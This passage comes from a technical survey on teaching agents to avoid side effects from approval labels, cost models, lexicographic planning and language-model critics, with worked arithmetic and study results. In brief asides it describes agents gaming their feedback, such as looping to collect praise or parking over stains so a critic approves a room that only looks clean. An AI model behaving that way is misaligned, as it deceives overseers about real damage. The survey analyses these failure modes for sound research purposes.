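For comparison, crowdworkers also gave a single overall preference between responses from the first round of training. They agreed with each other 61.65 per cent of the time on overall preference, 69.00 per cent on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety. In spot checks, the researchers agreed with at least 90 per cent of the separate judgements but fewer than 80 per cent of the overall ones. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with separate judgements.

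Dai and colleagues fit a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model, C, to the harm judgements. If σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, the cost model assumes

P(y₁ ranked more harmful than y₂) = σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂))

P(y marked harmful) = σ(C(y))

Rankings depend only on differences in cost, so adding 100 to every cost would not change how well the model fits them. The safe-or-harmful labels set the zero point that a limit on cost requires, by giving harmful responses positive costs and safe ones negative costs. Approval labels can provide a zero point for side effects too, because approving an action means judging it acceptable, not just better than another action.

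Training then maximises the predicted helpfulness R, subject to a limit on the average cost. The algorithm does this by maximising R − λC, where C is the cost, raising the multiplier λ when the average cost is over the limit and lowering it when the average is under. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Extreme weights sacrificed one goal to the other, and even moderate ones did worse than the adjustable multiplier. After three rounds of training with the adjustable multiplier, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. The separate labels don't account for the whole drop, because from the second round on the researchers also added prompts designed to provoke harmful responses.

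A limit on the average cost has a loophole when costs can be negative. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +5 average −0.4, which satisfies a limit of 0. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit the cost of every response, but used the average because the stricter limit is hard to enforce. A penalty function that never goes below 0 closes the loophole, because harmless responses can then no longer offset a harmful one.

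Later work mostly keeps the separate labels and changes how training uses them. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) again finds that models trained on separate labels do better than those trained on a single preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF offers no guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and tries to provide one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does not change the model's weights and instead applies the trade-off as the model generates text.

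These annotators compared finished texts at their own pace. A trainer with two buttons has to notice the damage, decide whether it is a fault in the task or a side effect, and press the right button in time, so the trainer may separate the two judgements less cleanly.

### Subtracting the value of the task

One button is enough if the designer knows q, the value the trainer places on an action for the task. The weighted penalty for the side effect is then q − h, where h is the trainer's feedback. For the fast push over the rug, q is 2 and the trainer's silence counts as 0, so the weighted penalty is 2. Chirra and colleagues avoid the subtraction in RLSF by assuming the task reward is known and asking only about safety.

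The subtraction requires a value for q in the trainer's units, and the task reward doesn't provide one. The task reward is −1 for every move, even one in the wrong direction, whereas a trainer reacts to progress. A better candidate is the advantage, multiplied by a factor that converts moves into button presses. The designer could estimate this factor on bare floor, where nothing can get stained. If the estimate is 50 per cent too high, a fast push over bare floor has a predicted label of 3 and an actual label of 2. The difference of 1 is then mistaken for a side-effect penalty, and this error is largest for the actions that serve the task best.

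Trainers' changing standards cause similar errors. The virtual dog's average rating for the same first step differed by 28 points between groups. If the designer subtracted a fixed task value from the ratings, the penalty function would include that whole difference, although the dog had damaged nothing.

### Comparing the same action across tasks

Suppose a robot sometimes pushes boxes to a door on the left and sometimes to a door on the right. A push towards the correct door scores +1, and a push away from it scores −1. A stain scores −2 whichever door is correct, because it is equally bad in both cases.

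| Push | Label when the goal is on the left | Label when the goal is on the right | Average | Average with ten times as many labels from the left-hand task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, over the rug | −1 | −3 | −2 | −1.18 |
| Left, over bare floor | +1 | −1 | 0 | +0.82 |
| Right, over bare floor | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.82 |

When each task has the same number of labels, the task values cancel and the average is exactly the penalty for the stain. If most labels come from the left-hand task, a harmless push to the right appears to warrant a penalty of 0.82.

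Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study this problem using comparisons from users who have different goals but the same idea of safety. They split each user's reward into a personal part and a shared part, which is −K for an unsafe action and 0 otherwise, and note that this split is not unique. If K is more than twice the largest personal reward a run could contain, every user prefers every safe run to every unsafe one. For a ten-step run with a personal reward of up to 1 per step, K must be more than 20. Under this condition, a single reward model with enough data learns the same preference for safe runs. The condition suits catastrophic side effects better than minor ones, since users may well disagree about whether a shortcut is worth a little dirt.

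Lin and Brown also prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the data, the learned model ranks all runs as that group would. They tested a milder case in which most users shared one goal and supplied ten times as much data as the rest. The model scored safe runs above unsafe ones, but it also overrated runs that suited the majority's goal. Adding its output to the reward for a new task would therefore reward the agent for pursuing the old goal as well as for being safe. They instead learn a set of skills from the comparisons, then train a second policy to choose among them using only the new task's reward. In simulated tasks, this greatly reduced unsafe behaviour, and the agents did about as well at the task as agents trained on the true safety signal.

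### Adding approval to an existing reward

An agent with a separate estimate of the damage has to combine it with its task reward. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried eight ways of adding TAMER's predictions, Ĥ, to an agent that learns from a coded reward, aiming to speed up learning on the hill-climbing car task. They treated the coded reward as flawless and the trainer as fallible, so they wanted the trainer's influence to fade and leave the best policy unchanged.

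That fading would bring side effects back, as with DQN-TAMER. Knox and Stone did not test side effects, so the right-hand column below is inferred from how each method works.

| What the agent does with Ĥ | Would it keep the robot off the rug? |
|---|---|
| Adds it to the reward | Yes, if its weight doesn't fade and it covers only damage |
| Adds it to the estimated long-term value, but only when choosing an action | Yes, on the same conditions, but it looks just one step ahead |
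| Lets TAMER choose the action with some probability | Only on the steps TAMER chooses |
| Uses it as the starting estimate of long-term value | No, because later task rewards overwrite it |
| Adds it to the value estimate for both choosing and learning | Probably not, because learning tends to cancel it out |
| Supplies it as an extra input to the value estimate | No, because the task reward decides how much it counts |
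| Offers TAMER's choice as an extra action | No, because the task reward decides whether to take it |
| Rewards changes in the best available Ĥ from one state to the next | No, because the changes cancel over a run, apart from the start and end |

Knox and Stone multiplied the fading weights by 0.98 after every run. At that rate, a weight that starts at 1 falls below 0.1 after 114 runs. Three pushes over the rug, penalized 10 each, then count for less than the detour's three extra moves.

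The first two methods in the table performed differently when a person trained the agent while it was also learning from the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011) compared them in 120 sessions, with two of its authors as trainers. Using Ĥ only to choose actions improved on learning from the reward alone, whether training began at the start or after 20 or 60 runs. Adding Ĥ to the reward helped at first, but performance collapsed within 50 runs of the end of training and took about 100 more runs to recover.

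Knox and colleagues attribute the collapse to the agent adding up predicted human signals over many steps, as in the praise-collecting loops. Recording approval as 0 removes the praise, so adding a penalty function to the reward should be safer than adding Ĥ was for the car. But if the trainer also disapproves of steps that lead towards damage, the agent could be penalised several times for one stain. Using the signal only to choose the next action avoids this.

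### The task first, side effects second

Saisubramanian and colleagues use lexicographic planning, which ranks the two objectives instead of adding them together. The planner first finds how well the robot can do its task, then minimises side effects among the policies that do the task well enough. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020) gives a practical reason for leaving the task reward unchanged: changing it could spoil behaviour that engineers have already tested, such as a self-driving car yielding to pedestrians.

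A strict dictionary order would protect the rug only if a clean route were exactly as fast as the dirty one. The slack, δ, loosens this order. Saisubramanian and colleagues calculate the slack needed to avoid all side effects as follows:

1. Find the best policy for the task and record its expected reward from the start.
2. Disable every action that causes a side effect.
3. Find the best policy again. If none completes the task, return infinity.
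4. Otherwise, return the difference between the two expected rewards.

For the ten-move route and the thirteen-move detour, with each move costing one unit and γ = 0.95, the calculation is

over the rug: 1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁹ = (1 − 0.95¹⁰) / 0.05 = 8.03

around it: (1 − 0.95¹³) / 0.05 = 9.73

δ = 1.71, before rounding the two costs

If the answer is infinite, or more than the user will accept, the user has to choose a slack. In their tests with unavoidable side effects, Saisubramanian and colleagues allowed 15 per cent of the task's expected cost. They warn that the planner will use all its slack, even for a tiny reduction in damage. Discounting can make this worse, because the planner may use its slack to take a longer route to the same rug, since a later stain counts for less.

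The algorithm also needs information about which actions cause side effects. If a trainer wrongly disapproved of an old doormat, the algorithm disables the doormat as well as the rug and requires more slack than it would for the rug alone.

### The per-state bound rules out the detour

The planning method that Saisubramanian and colleagues adopt does not apply the slack to the route as a whole. It goes through the states one by one and removes any action that costs too much compared with the best action there:

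keep a in state s only if maxₐ′ Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) · δ

Q(s, a) is the long-term task reward for taking action a in state s and then doing as well as possible. In the example, the bound is 0.05 × 1.71 = 0.085. If the detour begins with a single turn that commits the robot to all thirteen moves, that turn loses 1.71, which is 20 times the bound. The planner therefore removes the turn, and the robot crosses the rug, which the slack was calculated to prevent.

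Turning off gradually doesn't help. Wasting one move when the goal is n moves away adds a move at the end of the route, at a discounted cost of γⁿ. The robot starts ten moves from the goal, so its first wasted move costs at least 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, about seven times the bound. The same happens at other lengths. If the dirty route takes N moves and the clean one takes k more, the bound is

(1 − γ)δ = γᴺ(1 − γᵏ)

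which is always less than γᴺ, the least that the first wasted move can cost. So when every move costs one unit and has a certain outcome, this slack never admits a longer route, at any discount factor below 1.

The bound comes from *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015). It guarantees that the total loss stays within δ even if the agent gives up as much as it can at every step. Losing η each time adds up to η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ), so η has to be (1 − γ)δ. A detour loses a lot at one or two turnings and nothing afterwards, so it fails the test at the turning although its total loss is within the slack. Wray and colleagues say that users can relax this worst-case bound in practice.

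Relaxing the formula enough to allow a first wasted move that costs 0.60 would remove its guarantee that the box arrives. The slack would have to be at least 0.60/0.05, or about 12, and a robot that wanders forever has a total cost of 20, which is also about 12 more than the best route.

Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that their algorithm returns the smallest slack that avoids side effects, but the proof compares whole policies and leaves out the per-state bound. They state the bound and use γ = 0.95 in their experiments, yet damage tended to fall as they raised the slack from 40 to 100 per cent of the calculated value. Under the strict bound, damage couldn't fall this way in the box task if its moves were deterministic, so their planner probably applied the slack more loosely. In Srivastava and colleagues' experiments, the strict bound prevented the comparison planner from ever wrapping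 the box.

Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, say directly that the per-state method rules out too many actions, and that its result can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy. They apply the slack once, to the expected cost of the whole route:

minimise the expected side-effect cost, subject to task cost ≤ lowest possible task cost + δ

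The detour meets this condition exactly when δ is the calculated 1.71. The method takes more computation because the planner must solve a constrained problem. On one simulated racetrack, a standard solver had to consider all 74,636 states, but Miura and colleagues found a search method that needed to consider fewer than 4,500.

With less slack, the best policy may be random. Given half the slack, the robot would take the detour on half of its runs and cross the rug on the others. This halves the expected number of stains, which makes sense if each stain is equally hard to clean but helps little if the first one is permanent.

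### Weighted sums and hard limits

Instead of slack, a planner can use a weighted sum of reward and penalty, or the constrained problem's hard limit on the penalty. Suppose the robot pushes the box over the rug on its fifth, sixth and seventh moves, and each of these moves has a penalty of 10. The discounted penalties add up to 23.2. The table shows what each planner does if it must choose a single route and the only task reward is −1 per move.

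| Planner | Detour of 13 moves | Detour of 40 moves | No way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack of 1.71 on the whole route | Goes around | Crosses the rug | Crosses the rug |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.1 | Goes around | Crosses the rug | Crosses the rug |
| Weighted sum, weight 1 | Goes around | Goes around | Never delivers the box |
| Penalty limit of 0 | Goes around | Goes around | Has no solution |

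The weighted sum works sensibly only if the weight is in the right range. Below about 0.07, the robot ignores the rug even when the detour is short, and above about 0.5, it wanders forever instead of crossing it. That range also depends on the number used for "disapprove". If the designer had recorded each disapproval as 100 instead of 10, every weight would have to be ten times smaller. The planner with slack would still choose the same route, because multiplying all the penalties by ten doesn't change which policy has the lowest penalty. This is useful because the size of approval labels is arbitrary.

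Sometimes no weight gives the route the user wants. Suppose there is no discounting and the robot can also clip the corner of the rug, which takes twelve moves and has a penalty of 20. If the user accepts two extra moves, a planner that picks a single route within that slack would choose this one. A weighted sum ranks it above crossing the middle only if the weight is above 0.2, and above the thirteen-move detour only if the weight is below 0.05. Wray and colleagues prove a related result for planners whose priorities change from state to state, such as a car that puts speed first when its driver is alert and rest first when the driver is tired. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* identifies a condition under which no single reward function can represent a person's preferences.

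Miura and colleagues argue that a slack is often easier to choose than a limit, because people may know how much delay they would accept without knowing how much damage is possible. A slack also never makes a solvable task impossible, because the fastest route always satisfies it. But a slack limits only the delay. With a slack of 1.71, the robot will push its box through a glass cabinet if going around would add a delay of 2, so anything the robot must never break also needs a hard limit.

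## What approval labels reveal about severity

Once the agent knows that a "disapprove" was about the stain and not the robot's speed, it still has to choose the size of the penalty, and a yes-or-no label is little help with this. If v is the severity of a side effect and τ is the most the trainer will tolerate, the trainer disapproves when v is above τ and approves when it is below. From one label, the agent can learn which side of τ the severity is on, but not how far away it is. The agent doesn't know τ either, so the same "disapprove" can come from a tolerant person looking at a ruined carpet or a fussy one looking at a faint mark.

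### Strict and lenient approval

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested two simulated trainers, a strict one that disapproves of every side effect and a lenient one that disapproves only of severe ones. Neither specifies the size of the penalty, so the agent again records each disapproval as a penalty of 10.

| Side effect | True penalty | Recorded from strict labels | Recorded from lenient labels |
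|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Severe | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The experiments used two tasks, each with five layouts on a 15-by-15 grid, and averaged the results over 100 trials. In the box task, each push does mild damage on one type of surface and severe damage on another. In the driving task, a car has to reach a goal on a route with puddles. Each move has a cost of 2 at low speed and 1 at high speed, but driving through a puddle at high speed splashes water, which is severe if pedestrians are nearby and mild otherwise.

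The agent could ask for up to 7,000 labels. The table compares approval with three other kinds of feedback, all of them simulated.

| Feedback | What the agent records | When a clean route exists | When none exists (box task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties for random actions | The true penalty | Much less damage after 500 questions | Similar |
| Strict approval of random actions | 10 for any side effect | Much less damage after 500 questions | Worse |
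| Lenient approval of random actions | 10 for severe side effects only | Less effective, because mild damage continues | Similar |
| Corrections while the agent acts | 10 for every action except the one the trainer chose | Needs the fewest labels | Similar |
| Demonstrations of whole runs | 10 wherever the agent's plan differs from the trainer's | Better than no feedback, but more demonstrations don't always help | As good as the other methods |

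The car needs few corrections because each one labels every action in a state. It can move in four directions at two speeds, so one correction marks one move as acceptable and the other seven as harmful. If the trainer chose a slow move, three of those seven are also slow and are wrongly marked as harmful, since slow moves splash nobody. Corrections therefore guide the car well but don't reliably show which actions do damage. They also require someone to watch the whole time.

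Demonstrations have a similar fault, since the agent treats any difference between its plan and the trainer's as a side effect. It also learns nothing about places the trainer never went. Approval avoids this bias because its random questions cover the whole grid. In the driving task, 500 questions were enough, probably in part because the random forest had to learn at most eight combinations of speed, puddle and pedestrians, far fewer than a real street has.

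### Choosing the lesser harm

A clean route has a total penalty of 0, and every other route has a higher one, whether the agent records a disapproval as 1 or 100. So strict approval works when a clean route exists.

When every route does some damage, the amounts matter. Imagine that one route takes m pushes over a washable mat, which is mild damage, and the other takes s pushes over an antique rug, which is severe. Without discounting, the planner compares these totals:

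| Penalties used | Mat | Rug | Takes the mat if |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 5m | 10s | m < 2s |
| Strict | 10m | 10s | m < s |
| Lenient | 0 | 10s | always |

If the rug takes two pushes and the mat takes three, the mat is the better choice, with a total penalty of 15 against the rug's 20. Strict labels penalize every harmful push equally, which raises the mat's total to 30 and leaves the rug's at 20, so the robot ruins the rug to save one push. If the mat instead takes five pushes, the rug is slightly better, but lenient labels ignore mild harm however much of it there is, so the robot still goes over the mat.

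In the experiments, strict approval did noticeably worse once damage was unavoidable, as we would expect from this arithmetic. That evidence comes only from the box task, because the car can always avoid splashing anyone by slowing down.

Labels from a strict trainer and a lenient one are more useful together. If both trainers judge the same action and the agent averages their labels, it gets 0 for no side effect, 5 for a mild one and 10 for a severe one. These averages match the actual penalties exactly only because the mild penalty is half the severe one, but the agent can still infer from a disagreement that the severity lies between the two trainers' thresholds.

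Even correct disapprovals may not reduce the damage an agent does. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) had a simulated robot push a box through a room with a rug and a vase while a trainer judged each action. The robot then made a new plan without the actions the trainer had rejected. Even with a budget of 500 labels, it did about as much damage as a robot with no feedback, because the actions it chose instead could be just as bad or worse. The damage fell when a random forest extended the labels to situations the trainer had not judged.

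### When the state leaves out the surface

A forest can also generalize labels too far, as it did when Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type from the box robot's state. They also removed puddles and pedestrians from the car's state, which left the forest with only the car's speed to learn from. The forest learned less well in both tasks after these features were removed.

The conflicting labels also distort severity. If a fifth of the pushes that a strict trainer judges are over the rug, the average recorded penalty is 2 for every push in the room. Severe damage in one place then looks like slight damage everywhere. Two routes with the same number of pushes get the same total penalty, so the robot has no reason to go around the rug. Similarly, the car would learn a moderate penalty for speed and be as likely to slow down on a dry road as at a puddle.

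### Which side effects people tolerate

The simulated trainers had fixed thresholds. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out what real people would accept. They analysed 180 valid responses about a household robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor, and 180 about a self-driving car that gives its passengers an uncomfortable ride.

| Side effect | Would tolerate it |
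|---|---|
| Robot sprays the wall | 76.7% |
| Car drives fast through potholes | 87.8% |
| Car brakes hard at stop signs | 57.2% |

On a scale from 1 to 5, the average tolerance was 3.06 for the robot and 3.17 for the car. Most people were lenient about bumps but divided about hard braking. If an agent asked one random person whether hard braking was acceptable, the answer would depend almost as much on the person as on the braking.

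These answers are only an indirect guide to approval labels. The respondents only imagined the side effects, and people can tolerate something without approving of it. A passenger who can tolerate the bumps may still press "disapprove" in the hope of a smoother ride. The wording of the trainer's instructions could therefore make the same person strict or lenient.

### Counting disapprovals

Because people disagree, the share who disapprove contains information that a single label does not. A common assumption is that the probability of disapproval rises with severity along a logistic curve:

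P(disapprove) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v − τ))

At the threshold the probability is one half, and one unit above it the probability is 73 per cent. If a share p of the labels are disapprovals, the best estimate of the distance from the threshold is

v − τ = ln( p / (1 − p) )

| Disapprovals | Estimated distance above the threshold | Standard error with 10 labels | Standard error with 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
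| 6 in 10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 9 in 10 | 2.2 | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| 10 in 10 | No upper limit | – | – |

With only ten labels, six of them disapprovals, the standard error is larger than the estimate, so the severity could easily be below the threshold.

The same formula puts the survey answers on one scale. About 12 per cent of respondents would not tolerate the potholes, which puts that side effect 1.97 units below the typical threshold. About 43 per cent would not tolerate the hard braking, which puts it 0.29 units below. Hard braking is therefore about 1.7 units more severe than the potholes, although no respondent had to give either one a number.

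The method depends on disagreement among labels. If a perfectly consistent trainer labels the same side effect ten times, the agent learns no more than it did from the first label. If ten different people label it, the share who disapprove measures how widely people object, which may differ from how bad the side effect is for the person who bears it. When a cleaning spray triggers one resident's asthma and the other nine barely notice it, averaging their labels hides the severe harm to that resident, because one disapproval in ten puts the spray 2.2 units below the threshold.

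At the other end of the curve, bad and terrible side effects get almost the same labels. Ten disapprovals in a row would have less than a 5 per cent chance if the side effect were less than about 1.05 units above the threshold, so they give the agent a lower limit on that distance but no upper one. A scratch that nearly everyone dislikes, 5 units above the threshold, gets ten disapprovals out of ten about 94 per cent of the time, and a fire, 50 units above it, practically always does. To tell them apart, the agent would have to wait for someone to approve of the scratch, which happens about once in 150 labels.

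A designer could avoid the wait by having the agent ask whether the scratch would be acceptable if it saved ten minutes, an hour or a day, instead of just whether it is acceptable. Most people would accept the scratch if it saved enough time but would never accept the fire. The agent could also ask how much people would pay to prevent a side effect. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's survey, 74 per cent of respondents were willing to lay a protective sheet to prevent the household robot's side effects, and 64 per cent of those, or just under half of all respondents, would pay $10 for it. Repeating the question at higher prices would show how quickly that share falls.

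### Grades and their uneven scales

Another solution is to let the trainer grade severity as "none", "mild" or "severe", using two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. A "mild" label places the severity between τ₁ and τ₂. The "severe" grade still has no upper limit, and the fire and the scratch may both receive it.

Severity grades rank side effects but don't show how much worse one grade is than another. Anand and Saisubramanian convert the three grades to penalties of 0, 5 and 10, so the planner treats two mild side effects as equal to one severe one. With penalties of 0, 1 and 10, it would take ten mild ones to equal a severe one. The trainer's labels are consistent with both scales, so the designer has to decide how many mild side effects equal a severe one.

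In the simulations, approval with a severity grade performed much like plain approval, and both needed many labels. When the two were mixed, the agent needed far more labels to learn the true severities, probably because it records every plain disapproval as severe, so a mild side effect is labeled "severe" under one type of question and "mild" under the other. Both types of approval worked considerably better when the agent combined them with corrections.

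People also use a finer scale differently. One trainer may give 4 out of 10 for a faint mark and 6 for a ruined carpet, while another gives 7 for the mark and 10 for the carpet. If the agent pools their grades, the second trainer's faint mark looks worse than the first trainer's ruined carpet. The agent could rescale each person's grades, but that assumes they have all judged a similar mix of damage. A trainer who gives only low grades may be sparing with high ones, or may have seen only faint marks. In the 2026 version of *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and colleagues cite work by Huang, Aronson and Short that models how people differ in strictness, bias, and how often and how quickly they respond.

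One person's grades can also shift over time, even if the damage stays the same. Part of the strength of a reaction may be surprise. Suppose a trainer expects a stain with probability p and reacts only to the difference between what they expected and what happened. A stain of severity v then draws a signal of

−(1 − p) · v

If v is 10, a trainer who thought a stain had a 10 per cent chance gives a signal of −9, and one who thought it had a 90 per cent chance gives −1. A robot that stains the rug every day would therefore get milder complaints than one that does it once a year. This is policy-dependent feedback, as with the virtual dog whose earlier walks changed how people rated the same step.

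Loss of patience would have the opposite effect from surprise. In the tolerance survey, 34 per cent of respondents for the robot and 43 per cent for the car said that their trust might suffer if the side effects did not decrease over time. Such people may react more strongly to the tenth stain than to the first, and an agent that treats the strength of a signal as severity would then record a higher penalty for the same stain. Yes-or-no labels are less vulnerable because they do not record strength, though a trainer's threshold for disapproval can also drift.

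### Ratings against other kinds of feedback

Metz and colleagues compared ratings from 1 to 10 with five other types of feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (one score for a group of similar situations and actions) and comparisons between two descriptions. They used ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. A program generated all the feedback from a known task reward, so the study concerns how well agents learn tasks, not how well they avoid side effects.

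With error-free feedback, several types of feedback performed about equally well, and the two based on descriptions were generally the best. When Metz and colleagues added random errors, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons drifted further from the true reward than those learned from descriptions. However, a closer match to the true reward did not reliably produce a better agent.

The simulated raters were more orderly than people are likely to be. The program divided the range of total rewards into ten equal intervals and gave each interval a grade, so the step from 1 to 2 represented the same difference in reward as the step from 9 to 10. Its errors were random and centred on the right grade, unlike those of a trainer who never uses the ends of the scale. Metz and colleagues recommend fitting the simulated errors to measurements from people.

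Descriptions that cover a group of actions look promising for side effects, because a trainer could say once that pushing a box over any rug is bad instead of judging each push. But someone has to form the groups first, and a group that includes pushes over both old doormats and antique rugs would assign them the same severity.

### Letting the agent choose the question

Since each kind of feedback has different weaknesses, the agent could choose among them as it learns. The adaptive method that Anand and colleagues describe repeats four steps:

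1. Group the states by their features, such as whether a vase is present and whether the floor has a carpet.
2. Pick states to ask about, taking more from groups where the person's last answers contradicted the agent's predictions.
3. Choose a feedback format and ask.
4. Retrain the model that predicts severity, and stop when the budget runs out or the predictions match the answers closely enough.

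In the 2024 version, the agent chooses the format f with the highest value of

ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √( log t / (n_f + ε) )

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer in that format, and C(f) is the effort it takes. V_f is the average mismatch between the person's labels and the retrained model's predictions, t is the number of the current round, and n_f is how often the agent has received that format. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The second term favours formats the agent has rarely received. Anand and Saisubramanian call V_f the information gain, but the formula divides by it, so a format scores higher when the model predicts that format's labels well.

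The mismatch is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the 2026 version, the agent calculates it from the share of a state's actions in each severity category. If one of four actions is severe and the model marks the wrong one as severe, both distributions are 75 per cent "none" and 25 per cent "severe", so the mismatch is 0. In principle, the agent could therefore stop asking while the wrong action is still marked as severe.

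In simulation, the method matched or beat the alternatives. One task was set in a city where every route damaged some grass, and driving over wet grass was worse. The average cost of reaching the goal rose from 36 for an agent that ignored the damage to 49 for the adaptive agent, close to the 51 for an agent given every penalty.

The 2026 version adds a study in which 30 people taught a real robot arm to put a plush toy and a rigid box into bins without hitting the objects on the table. Hitting a fragile object with the box counted as severe. Hitting a fragile object with the toy or a sturdy object with the box counted as mild. Each person tried four ways of choosing questions, including an earlier method by Ghosal and colleagues that chooses a format according to how reliably the person answers in it.

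| How the agent chose its questions | Average penalty (standard error) | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive method | 3.83 (1.21) | 2.34 |
| Ghosal and colleagues' method | 5.00 (0.00) | 2.64 |
| Adaptive states, demonstrations only | 10.50 (0.37) | 2.56 |
| Random states, adaptive format | 11.55 (1.57) | 2.26 |

Choosing the states well clearly mattered, and so did using more than one format. The adaptive method's lead over Ghosal and colleagues' method is much less certain, because the gap of 1.17 is about one standard error. Its results also varied far more from person to person. If the standard error covers the 30 participants, the standard deviation is about 6.6, so some of the adaptive robots must have had damage scores well above 5. Someone with a valuable vase might prefer the method that reliably scored 5, equivalent to one mild collision.

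Approval had the lowest average workload of the formats, at 2.11. The only significant difference between formats was with demonstrations, which averaged 2.62. Among the four ways of choosing questions, workload differed significantly only between random states and Ghosal and colleagues' method, so the study doesn't establish that the adaptive method is less work.

Participants could approve, correct, rank or demonstrate, but the study left out formats for grading severity. Someone who watched a simulation of the toy nudging a vase could only answer "no", as they would if the box smashed it.

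## Language models in place of the human trainer

RLSF's obstacle tasks needed more labels than any person could give, but a language model could supply them. A model that judges an agent's actions in place of a human trainer is called a critic model. Some developers train the agent on the critic's judgments, as TAMER and COACH do with a person's signals. Others use the critic as a classifier that allows or blocks each of the agent's tool calls before it runs, similar to the Blocker that Saunders and colleagues trained. Blocking doesn't teach the agent a penalty, though a developer can save the blocked actions and train on them later.

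### How a verdict becomes a penalty

Suppose a critic model judges the box-pushing robot from camera pictures. Each label takes four steps:

1. A program writes a prompt containing the owner's request, the robot's latest action, and pictures of the room before and after it.
2. The prompt ends with a question, such as whether the action damaged anything the owner would mind about.
3. The model answers yes or no, gives a grade, or writes a critique.
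4. The program turns the answer into a number, such as 10 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

A learning algorithm can then fit the penalty function ĉ to these numbers, as it would to a person's labels. Each verdict is about a named action, so the algorithm doesn't have to estimate the trainer's reaction time. The question asks about damage without mentioning rugs, so a designer who forgot about the rug can still ask it, and a model trained on a lot of text about homes may well recognise a dirty streak as damage.

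Some programs also use the probability the model gives to "yes", so a 70 per cent "yes" becomes a penalty of 7. This penalty measures the model's confidence rather than the severity of the side effect. A faint smudge would get a 10 if the model were certain about it, while a ruined carpet would get a 7 if the model were only 70 per cent sure.

In 2022, Anthropic trained a chatbot partly on preferences from a language model, which compared pairs of responses against written principles. Robotics researchers then used vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to produce rewards. Some asked the model which of two pictures was closer to a described goal and fitted a reward to the answers. Others used the similarity between a picture and the description as the reward. Neither method accounts for side effects unless the description mentions them. A room with the box at the door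 matches "the box is at the door" whether or not the rug is dirty.

Many current methods have a language-model agent attempt the same task several times and compare the scores. If attempt i scores rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose one attempt in four stains the rug and scores −10, while the others score 0. The stained attempt gets an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others gets +0.58. If the stain had scored −1, the advantages would be the same, so dividing by the standard deviation removes the information about severity in the critic's scores. Adding the task reward before comparing the attempts would preserve some of that information. If all four attempts stain the rug equally badly, every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing.

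### Predicting the consequences first

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the critique as text rather than reducing it to a number. The critic first predicts in a few sentences what will happen after an action, then judges whether the action was the best choice and, if not, explains how to improve it. The agent uses this critique to revise the action. Training then makes the agent more likely to choose the revised action without the critique.

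The predictions improve with experience. After the agent acts, the model combines what happened next with a new prediction of the rest, and training moves the original prediction towards this better-informed one.

In one example, a customer of an online shop wants to make a couple of exchanges, but the shop's rules allow the agent to modify an order only once. When the agent is about to submit the first exchange, the critic predicts that a later request will fail because the order can no longer be changed, so the agent revises its action and asks the customer whether they want anything else modified. A critic that judged only the immediate result would have approved the exchange. Similarly, a robot's critic could object when the robot is about to enter a narrow passage that leads only to the rug.

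With a small language model, the method completed 42 per cent of retail tasks in a customer-service test, against 31 and 32 per cent for two standard reinforcement learning methods. With a larger model, it completed 56 per cent, against 52 and 49. The test catches some unwanted changes because it compares the shop's final database with the correct one. But someone had to write down the correct database beforehand, and designers can't do that for side effects they haven't thought of.

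The trained critic's predictions were still rough. Hong and colleagues converted the critiques into chances of success and compared these with the actual outcomes. The trained critic explained 33 per cent of the variation in retail outcomes, up from 18 per cent before training but below the 41 per cent for an ordinary numerical critic. The trained critic would probably do worse on a streak that dries brown after the last camera picture, because no observed outcome would correct its prediction.

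The same language model acts as both agent and critic, so the two can share a mistake. If the model doesn't associate wet cardboard with stains, the agent will push the box over the rug and the critic won't predict the stain. Training can also damage the critic. In every run, the model eventually became so bad at following the instructions for these roles that its score fell to 0, so Hong and colleagues stopped training before the decline became noticeable.

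A critic that predicts the agent's own later behaviour creates a further risk. Once a robot has learned to park over stains, an accurate prediction of what follows the push ends with a room that looks clean, so the critic may approve the push. MONA's kind of approval avoids rewarding such a plan because it doesn't depend on what this particular agent would do next.

### Critics that go out of date

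A critic that isn't updated can also become less useful as the agent trains. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, collected failed runs from early, middle and late in training and had another model describe what went wrong in each. The typical mistakes changed as the agent improved, so a critic suited to early mistakes gave worse advice later.

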